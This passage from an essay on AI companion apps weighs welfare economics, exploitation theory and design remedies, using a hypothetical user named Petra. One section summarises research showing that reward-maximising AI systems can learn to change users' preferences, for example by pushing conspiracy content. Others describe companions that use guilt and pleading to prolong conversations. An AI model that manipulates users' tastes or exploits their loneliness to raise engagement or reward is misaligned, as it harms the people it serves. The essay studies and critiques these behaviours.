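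The standard works well when Petra means to stop at eleven but carries on, though somebody could still defend her choice to carry on. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, note that some people would trust the earlier choice because temptation can't distort it, while others would say that we appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of us. At breakfast, Petra may underrate how much comfort the talk gives her at night. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choices alone can't settle which view is right.

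Firey objects to giving the long-run self any authority. A smoker who will die in a car crash next year has no old age to protect, and Firey thinks even a wiser future self has no right to dictate to the present one. This objection is stronger against a tax than against a time limit that Petra chooses for herself.

The standard has a more basic problem in the case where Petra has come to prefer the companion. She makes different plans in the two months, and removing temptation would not change any number in the table.

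### What all her selves can accept

Bernheim and Rangel propose a criterion that doesn't favour any of a person's conflicting choices over the others. One option is *unambiguously chosen* over another if the person never picks the second when both are available. This must hold under all *ancillary conditions*, which are features of the situation that may affect a choice but aren't part of the options, such as when the person chooses or how a shop displays the goods. If a shopper takes strawberry jam when it is the only flavour but leaves with nothing when it is one of thirty, neither taking the jam nor leaving with nothing is unambiguously chosen over the other.

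The criterion's rankings never form a cycle, so an adviser who follows it can't lead someone through a series of "improvements" back to where they started. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice.

The criterion can't rank Petra's friends against the companion because she picks her friends in January and the companion in December. It also counts anything she chooses freely as one of her best available options, so a company could use it to defend nearly any habit.

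The criterion is also poor at identifying slow harms. For people with Laibson's quasi-hyperbolic discounting, Bernheim and Rangel show that one plan is unambiguously better than another only if it is still better when its benefits are multiplied by the factor β again for each period of delay. If a period is a day and β is 0.95, a benefit 90 days away counts for about 1% of its full value, so giving up a companion AI now to have more friendships next year would almost never count as unambiguously better.

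Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to disregard some choices, such as those made in situations that confuse or manipulate the chooser. If the companion's guilt-inducing messages produced Petra's December preference, an analyst might drop her December choices and keep her January ones. This seems right, but the analyst would need evidence beyond her choices about how the preference arose.

The analyst also has to decide whether a habit is part of a person's real circumstances. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger this way, so wanting lunch at noon but not at three involves no conflict. If a habit is like hunger, friends were best for Petra in January and the companion is best for her in December. That would settle how she should spend this Friday, but not whether acquiring the habit was good for her.

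Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla (2004), in *Time-Inconsistency and Welfare*, ask which policies would benefit a smoker at every age. They argue that cigarette taxes alone would not, because a tax helps a smoker by restraining her future smoking, and a smoker near the end of her life has little future smoking to restrain. Gruber and Köszegi argue that a small tax does help her at every age. At each age, she loses almost nothing by smoking slightly less, and gains because she also smokes less at other ages. Much of the disagreement seems to come from how the tax revenue is used, since Gruber and Köszegi assume that the government returns it to smokers in each period.

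Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla's own solution also gives money back. A young smoker buys a licence that commits her to a higher cigarette price later, and her older self receives a fixed sum in compensation. Similarly, Petra could pay in January for a plan that charged her by the hour in December and refunded the expected cost as a lump sum. The refund would leave her no worse off in December, but each extra hour would still cost her money. To choose this plan, though, she would have to foresee in January how use would change what she wants. Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla accept that naive people would turn down such an offer, even if they would be glad of it at the end of their lives.

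The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), using a weighted average of what a person values at different times. With the ratings above, friends score higher if January's tastes get more than a third of the weight, but we can't determine the right weight from the ratings. It's also unclear whether a point in January is worth the same as a point in December, because the person giving the ratings has changed.

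### Well-being, whatever she wants

We could instead ask how well Petra's life is going, whichever evening she prefers. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) gives an example of why choices may be a poor guide to this. Someone splits a prize fairly with a partner because he would feel guilty keeping it all. He might be happier if somebody else gave him the whole prize, since he would then have the money without the guilt. His choices can't reveal this, because he would feel guilty if he chose that outcome himself.

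A companion can put its user in the same position. Suppose an evening out is worth 10 to Petra and an evening with the companion is worth 6, but guilt about leaving it "waiting" would reduce the value of going out by 5. She consistently stays in, because 6 is more than 5. If the companion didn't exist, she would go out and get the full 10. Her nightly choices don't show that she would be better off without it, and offering her the chance to delete it may not either, since deleting it might make her feel even guiltier.

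The usual objection to judging by well-being is that someone has to decide what it consists of. A person may reasonably want things that do not make her happier, and a researcher who counts only happiness will call her choice a mistake. Bernheim also sees serious conceptual problems with measuring well-being directly. He prefers to base welfare on choice, partly because deferring to people's choices may lead to better government even when those choices are imperfect. This is a good reason not to take Petra's companion away because of a questionnaire, but a weaker reason to ignore the questionnaire when studying how the companion affects her.

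### Training an AI on tastes that it can change

Engineers who train AI systems face the same choice between selves, often without noticing. They commonly describe the system's task as a *Markov decision process*. At each step, the system is in some state and takes an action, which affects the next state and earns a reward. The goal of training is to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes total reward. The standard version has a single, fixed reward function.

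*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets the reward function change. It adds a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", meaning any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how she would score an outcome. The AI's actions can alter θ as well as the outside world.

In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he scores this at −100, but seeing the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores it at +100. He returns to his old self if the AI stops. An AI that adds up his scores as he gives them loses 100 once and then gains 100 at every later step, so converting him is its best policy over three or more steps.

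This can happen without any engineer intending it. If the training program treats Bob's clicks as evidence of one fixed set of preferences, it can't distinguish an AI that serves him better from one that has made him easier to please. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a class of simple cases. If a person's average score would be higher after a permanent change in tastes than it could ever be without the change, an AI that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about, because gains that last long enough outweigh any initial loss.

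They then compare eight notions of what an aligned AI should maximise. Petra's case can have the same structure as Bob's. Suppose that each month for a year the companion either *cultivates* her, with messages that make her want it more, or does not. One month of cultivation changes her tastes, and one month without cultivation changes them back. A month of cultivation scores −10 by her January tastes and +10 by her changed tastes, and a month without it scores 0.

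| Notion | Whose scores count | What the companion does | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | Petra's at each moment | Cultivates her, for a total of 100 | Favours changing people who would then give higher scores |
| Final reward | Petra's at the end | Cultivates her, for a total of 120 | Accepts any change that she ends up approving |
| Initial reward | Petra's at the start | Leaves her alone | Locks in whatever tastes she started with |
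| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the AI | Leaves her alone | Gives no credit for helping her tastes improve |
| Constrained real-time | Petra's at each moment, with no influence on her tastes allowed | Leaves her alone | Often allows nothing except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Petra's at this step only | Leaves her alone | Accepts harmful influence that pleases her at once |
| Privileged reward | Those the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Somebody has to decide which tastes are correct |
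| ParetoUD | All her possible tastes, none of which may prefer inaction | Leaves her alone | Often allows nothing except inaction |

Most of these notions protect Petra, but those same notions would also forbid an AI running coach to help a user who hates running. Each month of encouragement scores −10 by the user's old tastes and +10 by the tastes of the keen runner she becomes, which are the same numbers as Petra's. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob. The influence can seem welcome when a different story is attached to the same mathematics, so we can't tell which notion is right from the mathematics alone.

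Optimizing initial reward can still lead an AI to influence people, even though it judges outcomes by what they wanted at the start. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into a poet's life, which he comes to hate, and then keeps him there because his earlier self wanted it. Initial reward can also lead a therapy chatbot to keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought if it learns what a user wants while he still endorses them.

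Having the system plan less far ahead is only a partial remedy. It rules out influence that takes many steps or is rewarded late, but it also makes the system ignore the later harm from influence that is rewarded immediately. For example, clickbait gets clicks immediately but later makes people trust the recommendations less. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A companion's hint that it has one more thing to say may similarly keep a user talking but reduce their trust later.

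Carroll and colleagues liken recommendation systems that learn from clicks to real-time reward. They liken training on people's ratings of finished answers to final reward, which may help explain why chatbots flatter their users. Both comparisons are approximate. The examples are deliberately tiny, so they prove that each notion can fail but not how often it would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues note that humans help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves, and they hope that AI systems can too.

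### Can limits on influence replace a choice of self?

Kanwal and Tran (2026) reply in *Constructive Alignment* that influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable, so designers should govern it rather than try to eliminate it. They think an AI following ParetoUD, the most cautious notion, would often do nothing in real life. They would instead let an AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, within limits on how it may change that person.

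One of their limits is *inner coherence*. People have immediate wants, practical goals, a sense of who they are, and deeper values, and an AI should not increase the conflict between these layers beyond some tolerance. Another, *reflective endorsement*, requires that the person, looking back at the end, would not strongly prefer that things had gone differently. They also want people's values to remain well informed and protected from manipulation.

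Coherence would help if Petra is breaking her own plans, because a companion that tempts her to keep using it past eleven sets her wants against her goals. It would help less if her tastes have changed, because a companion could remove her inner conflict by getting her to stop caring about her friends. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, since it relies on her December tastes. The limit on manipulation therefore matters a great deal, and designers would still have to define manipulation and decide how much is too much.

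*Moral Change or Noise* (2025), a paper on people whose moral judgments shift over time, also concludes that the cause of a change matters. It suggests that an AI should follow a person's later judgments if they reflect careful thought, and perhaps ignore changes that arose in other ways. Petra's ratings would be the same whether she came to prefer the companion by comparing it with her friends or because it made her feel guilty for going out, so we would need to know which happened.

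### What people would have to be paid to stop

A common way to value a free digital product is to ask how much people would have to be paid to give it up for a while. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025), participants saw a list of sums and said which ones they would accept to deactivate Instagram for a month. The researchers gave one in 150 participants, chosen at random, the chance to be paid up to $150 for following through. A participant's answers determine which offers she accepts, not how large the offers are, so exaggerating doesn't help her.

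People can answer honestly under this method, but a habit changes what their answers mean. In the worked example, the value of a day's access rises fivefold as Petra's habit forms, so a researcher might report that the companion has become five times as good for her. The table, which excludes temptation, shows what that report could conceal.

| | Utility with the companion today (pence) | Utility without it today (pence) | Value of a day's access (pence) |
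| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New user | 13.5 | 0 | 13.5 |
| Settled user, harmless stock (φ = 0) | 67.5 | 0 | 67.5 |
| Settled user, harmful stock (φ = −0.5) | −7.5 | −75 | 67.5 |

The payment measures only the difference between the first two columns. A harmful stock lowers both by the same amount, so the payment does not reflect that harm. In the last row, Petra would refuse 60 pence to go without the companion today, although she would have been better off if she had never started.

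Economists could try to allow for the habit by reporting a range. Bernheim and Rangel suggest finding the payment above which a person would always accept a change and the payment below which she would always refuse it. If we treat Petra's habit as an ancillary condition, her range runs from about £4 a month, below which she would refuse at both dates, to about £20, above which she would accept at both. But the whole range is positive even when φ is −0.5 and the companion has left her worse off, because projection bias prevents her from accounting for the long-term harm in any of her choices.

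A different problem arises when people look ahead. *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead* (Auer, 2026) shows that what a far-sighted buyer will pay for a habit-forming feature, such as sugar, combines today's benefit with the effect on her future enjoyment. The price she will pay understates today's enjoyment if sugar today makes tomorrow's less enjoyable, and overstates it if tomorrow's becomes more valuable to her. In Auer's data on households' breakfast cereal purchases, allowing for habits made their choices look more consistent. A payment may therefore include future effects that the user foresees but leave out those she doesn't, and the amount alone doesn't show whether she foresaw them.

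A short break can also mislead. Suppose the Petra with a harmful stock stops using the companion permanently. Her stock halves each month, so the harm from it fades gradually.

| Month after stopping | Utility a day if she stops (pence) | Utility a day if she carries on (pence) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −75 | −7.5 |
| 2 | −37.5 | −7.5 |
| 3 | −18.8 | −7.5 |
| 4 | −9.4 | −7.5 |
| 5 | −4.7 | −7.5 |
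| 12 | About 0 | −7.5 |

After losing the companion, she is worse off for four months and better off from the fifth. If we give every month equal weight, she needs about 20 months to make up for the bad start. A month-long trial would correctly find that the loss had hurt her during that month. The figures are invented, but the pattern would occur whenever a harmful habit takes much longer to fade than the trial lasts.

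Asking for the payment again after a break shows how much of the original figure depended on recent use. In the example, the value of a day's access falls from 67.5 pence to 36 after one month without the companion, and to about 24 after two. It would not fall this way if the user's taste were fixed. The drop can't show whether the recent use was harmful, because it is the same whatever φ is.

### Limits and ideals

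Asking people how much they would pay for a time limit measures only the temptation they expect and want to remove. Naive users offer nothing because they don't expect to be tempted. A user who has come to prefer her companion also offers nothing, because she is using it as much as she planned. Low offers therefore can't show that a habit is harmless.

Researchers can also ask people how much they would ideally use a product and compare the answer with their actual use. This detects temptation even in people who wouldn't pay for a limit, but the ideal itself changes with the habit. In the worked example, Petra's ideal for the coming evening is 36 minutes in her first month, and she talks for 54. Once she has settled, her ideal is 72 minutes and she talks for 90. The gap is 18 minutes both times, so a researcher who recorded only the gap would miss that her ideal had doubled.

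Some people also claim higher ideals than they hold. Firey, discussing cigarette taxes, cites the economist Kip Viscusi, who suspected that smokers exaggerate their wish to quit when surveyed, since few join programmes to help them stop even when it would be easy. Companion users may feel a similar pressure to say that they ought to talk less. Offering them a free usage limit, which they can accept or ignore, is a useful check on what they say.

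### Scales and company

Well-being questionnaires can detect harm that a user's choices don't reveal, but the results depend on which one researchers use and when. In the ChatGPT trial, two weeks without AI reduced loneliness but didn't detectably change mood. Zhao and colleagues found that, two weeks after the break ended, people who had taken it felt more competent and more in control of their lives, by about 0.18 of a standard deviation each. Neither difference was significant when the break ended. A team that chose its questionnaire after seeing the results could have reported either a benefit or no effect for the same people.

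The standards people apply when they answer can also shift. That may be why Ibrahim and colleagues' affirming AI left people less satisfied with their social lives. The dissatisfaction is still a real loss to the people who feel it, but a rating can fall even if the thing being rated hasn't changed. Questions about specific events, such as whether anyone listened to you today, should be less affected by such shifts than a general satisfaction score.

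Time with other people can be counted the same way even if a person's tastes change. If Petra went out nine evenings in January and twice in December, those counts are correct whether she prefers going out or staying in. But time alone is a poor measure of welfare, because an evening with a hostile flatmate counts as much as one with a close friend, and some people are happiest with little company. In an exploratory analysis by Zhao and colleagues, greater satisfaction with social contact after one week accounted for about twice as much of the later fall in loneliness as more time spent socialising did. Researchers should therefore ask people how satisfying their time with others was, as well as how much of it they had.

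### Which measures to combine

It may be most useful to measure how users' evenings go without the companion, because φ is the only part of the habit that affects those evenings. Researchers could ask consenting users to skip a few randomly chosen evenings and rate each evening the next morning. If ratings of the skipped evenings fall over the year, that would be a warning that the habit has made life without the companion worse. A comparison group of similar people who never started using a companion would help to separate the habit's effect from other causes, such as a hard winter.

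Researchers should recruit people when they first start using a companion and record their ideal use, social lives and well-being before the habit forms, because asking people later can't recover what they wanted at the start. For people who already have the habit, the best substitute is the six-month trial of limits proposed earlier, with the main well-being scales chosen before it begins.

After those months, participants should be free to choose how much to use the companion. They will have lived both ways fairly recently, and their habits will be weaker. Their choice would partly answer Elster's worry about December's tastes and Paul's worry about January's.

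For the three versions of Petra, we would expect roughly these results.

| Measure | Her taste has grown | She cannot keep her plans | The product created the want |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment to stop now | High | High | High |
| Gap between ideal and actual use | Small | Large | Small |
| Evenings without the companion, compared with January | As good as before | Depends on what the late nights have cost her | Worse |
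| Well-being after six months of lower use | The same or lower | Higher if she was losing sleep or friends | Higher once the want has faded |
| Her choice afterwards | Goes back to heavy use | Goes back with a limit | Often keeps her use low |

The amount people would have to be paid to stop using the companion is the same in every column, so it should never be the only measure of welfare. It is still useful for showing how attached people are and how much a sudden shutdown would hurt them. The gap between ideal and actual use identifies the broken plan. Telling a grown taste from a created want requires looking at both the evenings without the companion and the months of lower use.

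Real results will often conflict. After six months of talking less, Petra might be less lonely and see more of her friends, and still want her ninety minutes back. Researchers should report each finding separately, because a single average score would hide the conflict. Her choice would be a strong reason to let her have the companion, since she has tried both ways of living and her evenings are hers to spend, but the company couldn't cite it as evidence that the companion makes people less lonely.

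## When does a habit-forming companion exploit its user?

If a careful study finds that Petra's habit has left her worse off, the companion has harmed her, but the company may not have exploited her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), exploiting someone means taking unfair advantage of them by using their vulnerability for one's own benefit. A hobbyist who gave away a companion app that made people lonelier would harm its users without exploiting them, because the hobbyist would gain nothing.

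Manipulation and addiction also differ from exploitation. Manipulation influences people by getting around their judgement, for example through guilt. A companion that nags a user into seeing a doctor may manipulate him entirely for his own good. Addiction is a condition of the person, and a runner who can't rest an injured knee may be addicted even if no one profits from it.

*Ethics of the Attention Economy*, by Bhargava and Velasquez, argues that social media companies that addict their users harm them in a way that is both demeaning and exploitative. It is demeaning because users supply the data that platforms use to addict them, and exploitative because the internet has such a pervasive and legitimate role in people's lives. The first point applies closely to companion AI, since what Petra confides makes her companion harder to leave. The second applies better to an assistant she needs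 for work than to an app she could delete. But a test for exploitation shouldn't require addiction, because a company can also profit from a weakness as ordinary as failing to keep a bedtime.

### A bargain that leaves both sides better off

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer pointed out that exploitation can benefit both sides. Suppose someone finds a hiker lost in the desert and charges her $1,000 for a bottle of water. She would rather pay than die, so both gain, but the seller has still taken unfair advantage of her. Similarly, even if Petra is better off with her companion than without it, the company may still be exploiting her.

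Explaining why the water deal is unfair is surprisingly hard, because the hiker gets 99.9% of the gain if she values her life at $1 million. Wertheimer argues that a fair price is what an informed and unpressured buyer would pay in a competitive market. In the seventeenth century, John Locke similarly thought a merchant could fairly sell corn at the high market price in a town close to famine, but could not fairly charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sold for £100.

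Petra pays the same subscription as everyone else, so her complaint can't be about the price. The company gets extra use from her, and the loyalty that grows with it. The closest equivalent to Wertheimer's fair price is the amount of use she would agree to if she were informed and unpressured.

### Selling to people who misjudge themselves

Economists have studied how firms profit from customers who wrongly predict their own behaviour. In 2004, Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier showed that firms selling a tempting product to such customers charge above cost for each use, delay some fees, and make it costly to switch. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2008) extended this work to loans in *Exploiting Naivete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* and found that even a tiny misjudgement can be expensive.

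A small error in predicting one's own patience can be expensive, as an invented example shows. A borrower must repay £100 next month or £140 the month after. She expects that, next month, she will give later payments 0.72 of their full weight, but she will actually give them 0.7 (this is Laibson's β). She therefore expects to compare £100 now with 0.72 × £140, or £100.80, and to pay on time. When next month comes, she compares £100 with 0.7 × £140, or £98, and delays, so she pays £40 more. If her forecast had been exactly right, she would have foreseen the delay.

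Competition doesn't solve the problem. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, rival lenders compete away their profits by offering better terms at the start, but these terms encourage naive borrowers to borrow too much, because they don't expect to pay the penalty. When lenders can't tell naive borrowers from sophisticated ones, their profits on the naive borrowers offset their losses on the others. A companion company could do something similar by including half an hour a night in its subscription and charging a high price for every message after that.

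Triviza (2024), in *Optimal pricing scheme for addictive goods*, applies this kind of analysis to habits that customers don't foresee. She calls a contract exploitative if it takes more from the customer than it is worth to her, judged from the start. Suppose Petra expects a year with a companion to be worth £60. If the habit mostly adds pleasure and the year is really worth £100, the company can't charge the full £100, because she wouldn't sign up at that price. If the habit mostly does damage and the year is really worth £20, she may still pay £60. Failing to foresee the habit therefore protects Petra from exploitation when the habit is good for her and exposes her to it when the habit is bad. This result assumes that the company fixes all its prices in advance. An app that can raise its monthly fee after the habit has formed could also collect some of the value of a good habit.

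### Five conditions

These ideas suggest a test. A companion exploits its user if all five of these conditions hold:

1. The company gains from extra use.
2. The user would not endorse that use when planning ahead with accurate information.
3. A design feature causes the use by working through temptation, naivete, projection bias or loneliness.
4. A feasible design would serve the user better.
5. The company knew this or could have found out.

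A company that meets only some of the conditions may still have done something wrong, but the wrong is not exploitation in this sense.

### Does the company gain?

The philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis argues that an exploiter must benefit, because otherwise we couldn't tell exploitation from a failed attempt at it. The benefit doesn't have to be an overall profit. The competing lenders in Heidhues and Kőszegi's model make no profit, and many AI companies lose money. A company benefits if it earns more from a user with the habit-forming feature than it would without it. It could test this by giving the feature to randomly chosen users and comparing revenue from them with revenue from other users over a year or more, including advertising, message charges and renewals.

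A company that sells flat subscriptions can gain from an extra half hour of use if the stronger habit makes users willing to pay more to stay. The company may object that the extra time only adds to its costs. If the comparison shows no increase in renewals or other income, the company is right and has not exploited anyone.

### Would the user have planned it?

Researchers could show new users how sleep, friendships and daily use usually change over a year with a companion, then ask how much they want to be using it in six months. If the information was accurate and users later use the companion far more than they said they wanted to, they probably would not have endorsed the extra use.

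Researchers could interpret "what she would endorse" as what they think is good for her. To prevent this, the test should rely on choices that users actually made after seeing the information. Without such choices, the condition remains unproven.

Some people will also ask why Petra's plans at breakfast should count for more than her wishes at eleven at night. Heidhues and Kőszegi favour the earlier self's view because each week's impatient self is outnumbered by the many earlier selves who wanted to treat that week like any other. They also note that this choice hardly matters in their basic model, because the borrower's later self inherits too large a loan and is worse off too. Similarly, when Petra wants to keep talking at eleven on Friday, she has slept badly since Monday and may wish she had stopped sooner on the earlier nights.

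### Does a feature work through a weakness?

Better conversation increases use, so showing that a feature increases use is not enough to show that it exploits users. Researchers running a trial also have to find signs of how the feature works.

| Weakness | A feature that might use it | What a trial should find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temptation | A notification at eleven at night | People talk for longer that night, but would have turned the notification off at breakfast |
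| Naivete | A time limit that one tap removes | People overrun their forecasts, but by less once they see how wrong their past forecasts were |
| Projection bias | Free months while the habit forms, then a fee | Fewer people accept the offer after learning how their wants are likely to change |
| Loneliness | Remarks that discourage evenings out | Lonely people's use rises most, and they become no less lonely |

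Sellers profit from people's needs all the time, so profiting from loneliness isn't necessarily exploitation. The philosopher Richard Arneson argues that taking advantage of a vulnerability is wrong only if the deal is also unfair. For example, a shop does nothing wrong by selling a hungry person a sandwich at the normal price, even if she wouldn't buy it on a full stomach. By the same reasoning, a companion that relieves loneliness is a fair trade. But while a sandwich relieves hunger, *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) argues that companion companies can profit from prolonging the loneliness they claim to solve. The condition therefore covers only features that take advantage of loneliness to increase use without relieving it.

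Philosophers disagree about whether the source of a vulnerability matters. Hillel Steiner's theory requires an earlier injustice, while Robert Goodin holds that we should protect vulnerable people however they became vulnerable. Even if Petra chose her habit, she can still have a complaint against the company, just as someone who jumps into the sea on purpose and then regrets it has a complaint if her rescuer demands everything she owns. The company also helps to create the vulnerability. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* calls vulnerabilities that arise through continued interaction "emergent vulnerabilities". A check for vulnerability when Petra signed up in January would have missed the problem she had developed by December.

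### Could the company have done better?

Knox and colleagues define harm from a companion by comparing the user's life with two alternatives, one without the companion and one with a more responsibly designed companion. The companion has harmed the user if she is worse off than she would be in at least one of these alternatives. Suppose that, after paying her subscription, Petra gets £5 a month of value from a companion that pleads with her to stay, and would get £12 from the same companion without the pleading. She is £5 a month better off than with no companion but £7 worse off than with the version that doesn't plead, so by this definition the companion has harmed her. A trial that gave the two versions to different users and followed their well-being for several months would provide evidence on whether the pleading leaves users worse off.

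Some philosophers defend mutually beneficial deals with the *non-worseness claim*. It holds that selling a product can't be worse than not selling it if the company has the right not to sell, the customer agrees to the deal and gains from it, and nobody else is hurt. On this view, a trader who sells overpriced generators after a disaster does nothing worse than one who stays at home. Most theorists of exploitation are sceptical of this claim. It is also a weak defence of a design feature such as pleading, because the company has already decided to sell the companion and can remove the pleading without withdrawing the product.

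A "feasible" design has to mean one that the company could afford to run. Otherwise, this condition might seem to apply to every product, since any product could be better. Even with this limit, failing to offer the best possible companion is exploitation only if the other four conditions also hold.

### What did the company know?

Ferguson (2020), in *Are we all exploiters?*, explains why unfairness alone doesn't make a transaction exploitative. His bus ticket costs the same every day, but the ride is worth more to him when it rains or when he has a class to teach. Under theories that require a particular division of the gains, most of his journeys are unfair, sometimes to him and sometimes to the bus company, and usually neither can tell which. Ferguson concludes that an exploiter must also believe that the gain wrongs the other person, or be at fault for not realising it.

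Exploitation doesn't have to be intentional. In one of Ferguson's examples, a retailer opens a shop in a region for strategic reasons, foreseeing that local conditions will let it pay unfair wages. The low wages are only a side effect, but we can still blame the retailer for them. Steiner (2018) agrees in *Exploitation, Intentionality and Injustice*. Similarly, a company that trains its companion for engagement, and finds that the companion has learned to make people feel guilty, can't excuse itself on the grounds that nobody scripted this behavior.

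Internal experiments, complaints and usage logs could show what a company knew, but outsiders may struggle to get them. Gruber recalls in the policy magazine *Regulation* (2002) that the cigarette maker Liggett settled with five American states in 1996 and handed over secret documents on what the industry knew about the harm from smoking. A company could try to avoid creating such records by never measuring regret or lost sleep, but as Ferguson notes, most attempts to stay ignorant are themselves blameworthy. The company could have found out about a problem if an easy check would have revealed it.

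This condition may seem too generous, because Petra loses the same sleep whether or not anybody knew. Ferguson accepts that an innocent mistake can still be unfair to her. The company isn't to blame for such a mistake, but it loses that excuse once someone tells it what its product is doing.

### Four cases

A 71-year-old widower talks to a companion for an hour every morning. He knows it is an AI, has read about the risks, still sees his daughter on Sundays, and would make the same choice again. The company gains from his grief, as a florist does. Because he endorses the use, the company isn't exploiting him, even if his neighbours find the habit sad. That could change if the companion started to discourage his visits with his daughter.

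A student plans to spend 30 minutes a night with a companion that shows adverts, but averages 80. The company has records of him setting a time limit forty times and lifting it each time. In a trial, students like him average 65 minutes when late-night notifications are switched off. The notifications therefore explain about 15 of his 50 unplanned minutes, and the company meets all five conditions for those 15. The other 35 may be no different from staying up too late with a good novel, unless the trial also shows that a limit that was harder to lift would have prevented them.

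**A user whose wants have changed.** Petra now endorses her ninety minutes, partly because her companion made her feel guilty about evenings away from it. If guilt produced her approval, that approval isn't evidence that the company is treating her fairly. Her choice after several months of lower use, with a companion that doesn't plead, would be better evidence. If she still wants the ninety minutes then, the company isn't exploiting her now, though it may have exploited her in the spring, when she stayed in on evenings she had meant to spend with friends. If she has never tried using it less, we can't use this test to judge her present use.

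A user who says goodbye has made it fairly clear that she doesn't want to keep talking. If the app then pleads with her to stay, she may keep talking without enjoying it. The farewell experiments showed that such messages can keep people in a conversation out of curiosity or politeness instead. Curiosity and politeness both count as temptation here, because people feel their pull when leaving and not when planning their evening. The app could easily say a plain goodbye, and any company could find these pleas by reading a sample of its own farewells.

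The doubtful condition for exploitation is whether the company gains. A company paid by advertisers probably profits when its companion hints that there is one more thing to say, since the hint doesn't put users off the app. If so, the company exploits its users, though each hint takes only a minute or so of their time. A plea that makes users feel guilty may drive away enough customers to lose the company money. In that case the plea is manipulative, and perhaps an attempt at exploitation, but it isn't exploitation because the company doesn't gain.

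### Don't human friends do the same?

The test applies to people in the same way as to companies. Friends also make us want to spend time with them, and few of us plan how much. Most friendships pass easily, because we endorse the time we spend on them and our friends don't use a weakness to get more of it. But suppose a man sulks whenever his lonely flatmate goes out, because he wants her to stay in and pay for dinner. He meets all five conditions for exploitation, and her other friends would say he was using her.

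Knox and colleagues compare possessive companions with toxic human relationships. They cite a complaint to the FTC alleging that Replika overwhelmed new users with declarations of love, a tactic reportedly common in abusive relationships. Unlike a possessive person acting on instinct, however, a company can test many versions of a plea on its users and keep whichever works best.

When a friend tells Petra "I missed you", it is usually true and a good reason to ring her. If the companion has no feelings, the same words don't give Petra that reason to stay in and talk to it.

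### Is the test paternalistic?

The test compares people's use with their own informed plans, and it evaluates the company's conduct rather than theirs. It doesn't involve telling the widower that his mornings are bad for him, which would be paternalistic. If a user knows the risks, has tried talking less and still wants to talk for three hours a day, anyone applying the test has to accept her choice.

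Wertheimer distinguishes between how wrong exploitation is and what others may do about it. Someone can therefore conclude that an app exploits its users and still oppose banning it.

Interventions also differ in how much they restrict people who have no problem. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, replacing loans that carry heavy penalties with simple ones at a steady interest rate helps slightly naive borrowers, while sophisticated borrowers can still reach the best outcome by their own long-term standards. Very naive borrowers may need more help. Cigarette taxes are less targeted, because contented smokers pay them too. Even so, Gruber reports that he and Sendhil Mullainathan found higher well-being among smokers in the United States and Canada when cigarette taxes were higher. He admits that this wasn't an ideal experiment, but the finding is hard to explain if the taxes only took away something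 that smokers had wisely chosen.

### Where the test gives no verdict

In most real cases, nobody outside the company can apply the test, because the company holds the trials and logs.

Some features also help one user and harm another. A companion's memory lets the widower talk about his wife without explaining who she was, but it may keep the student up until one in the morning. We can use the test to judge how memory affects each of them, but not to decide whether a company should offer a feature that helps 95 users in a hundred and harms five. That decision depends on how large the benefits and harms are, and on whether the company can protect the five without taking the feature away from the rest.

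The test is harder to apply to children because it relies on the user's own plans. Gruber notes that more than three-quarters of American smokers start before they are 19, and that minimum ages for drinking and voting already reflect society's doubts about young people's judgement. A thirteen-year-old might sincerely endorse spending four hours a day with a companion, but her endorsement shouldn't settle whether it exploits her.

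The test also covers only extra use, not price. If a company tripled the widower's fee because its data showed that he would never leave, he might not spend an extra minute talking, but he would be in much the same position as Locke's captain. The test can't judge a whole society either. Muldoon and Parke argue that companion apps are filling a gap left by shrinking mental health services and community facilities. A lonely person might get fair treatment from the app and still have good reason to complain that nothing else was available.

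## Which designs and rules protect users?

A company can often stop exploiting its users by changing one feature, but the right change depends on which weakness the feature exploits. For example, a time limit can help a user who doesn't stick to her own plans, but not a user whose desire was created by the companion. Most of the evidence on remedies comes from social media, and the strictest American companion law so far protects only children.

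### Limits and delays

A usage limit that someone sets at breakfast works because she feels no temptation when she sets it. If she can never lift it, it will sometimes stop her on a night when she has good reason to talk, and she may then get rid of it. If she can lift it with one tap, it hardly restrains her. Allcott and colleagues suggest letting users extend their limit after a wait of a few minutes.

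Suppose Petra, judging in advance, values another half hour of talk at 5 pence less than going to bed. At eleven, temptation adds 15 pence to the appeal of talking, so she carries on. Now suppose she has to wait ten minutes for more time, and temptation halves for every five minutes between the choice and the talk. Temptation then adds less than 4 pence when she decides, so she goes to bed. With a two-minute wait, it would add more than 11 pence, which is enough to keep her up. After a family row, when talking is worth 20 pence more to her than sleep, she can still ask for more time and talk after the ten-minute wait.

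Nobody yet knows how long the wait should be. Allcott and colleagues are still comparing the delays they tested in their social media experiment. Most limits built into phones, including Apple's and Google's, have no delay.

None of the companion trials described earlier gave people time limits, and temptation may fade more slowly in the middle of a conversation. If the companion has just hinted that it has something to tell Petra, a ten-minute wait may only make her more curious. A companion with a time limit should therefore change what it says as the limit approaches.

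A company could offer a time limit that changes nothing. It could set the default at three hours, which Petra never reaches, or apply the limit to the app but not to the website. It could also fill the waiting screen with the companion's face and a message saying it looks forward to her return. A regulator should therefore check both whether limits exist and how often people stop when they reach them.

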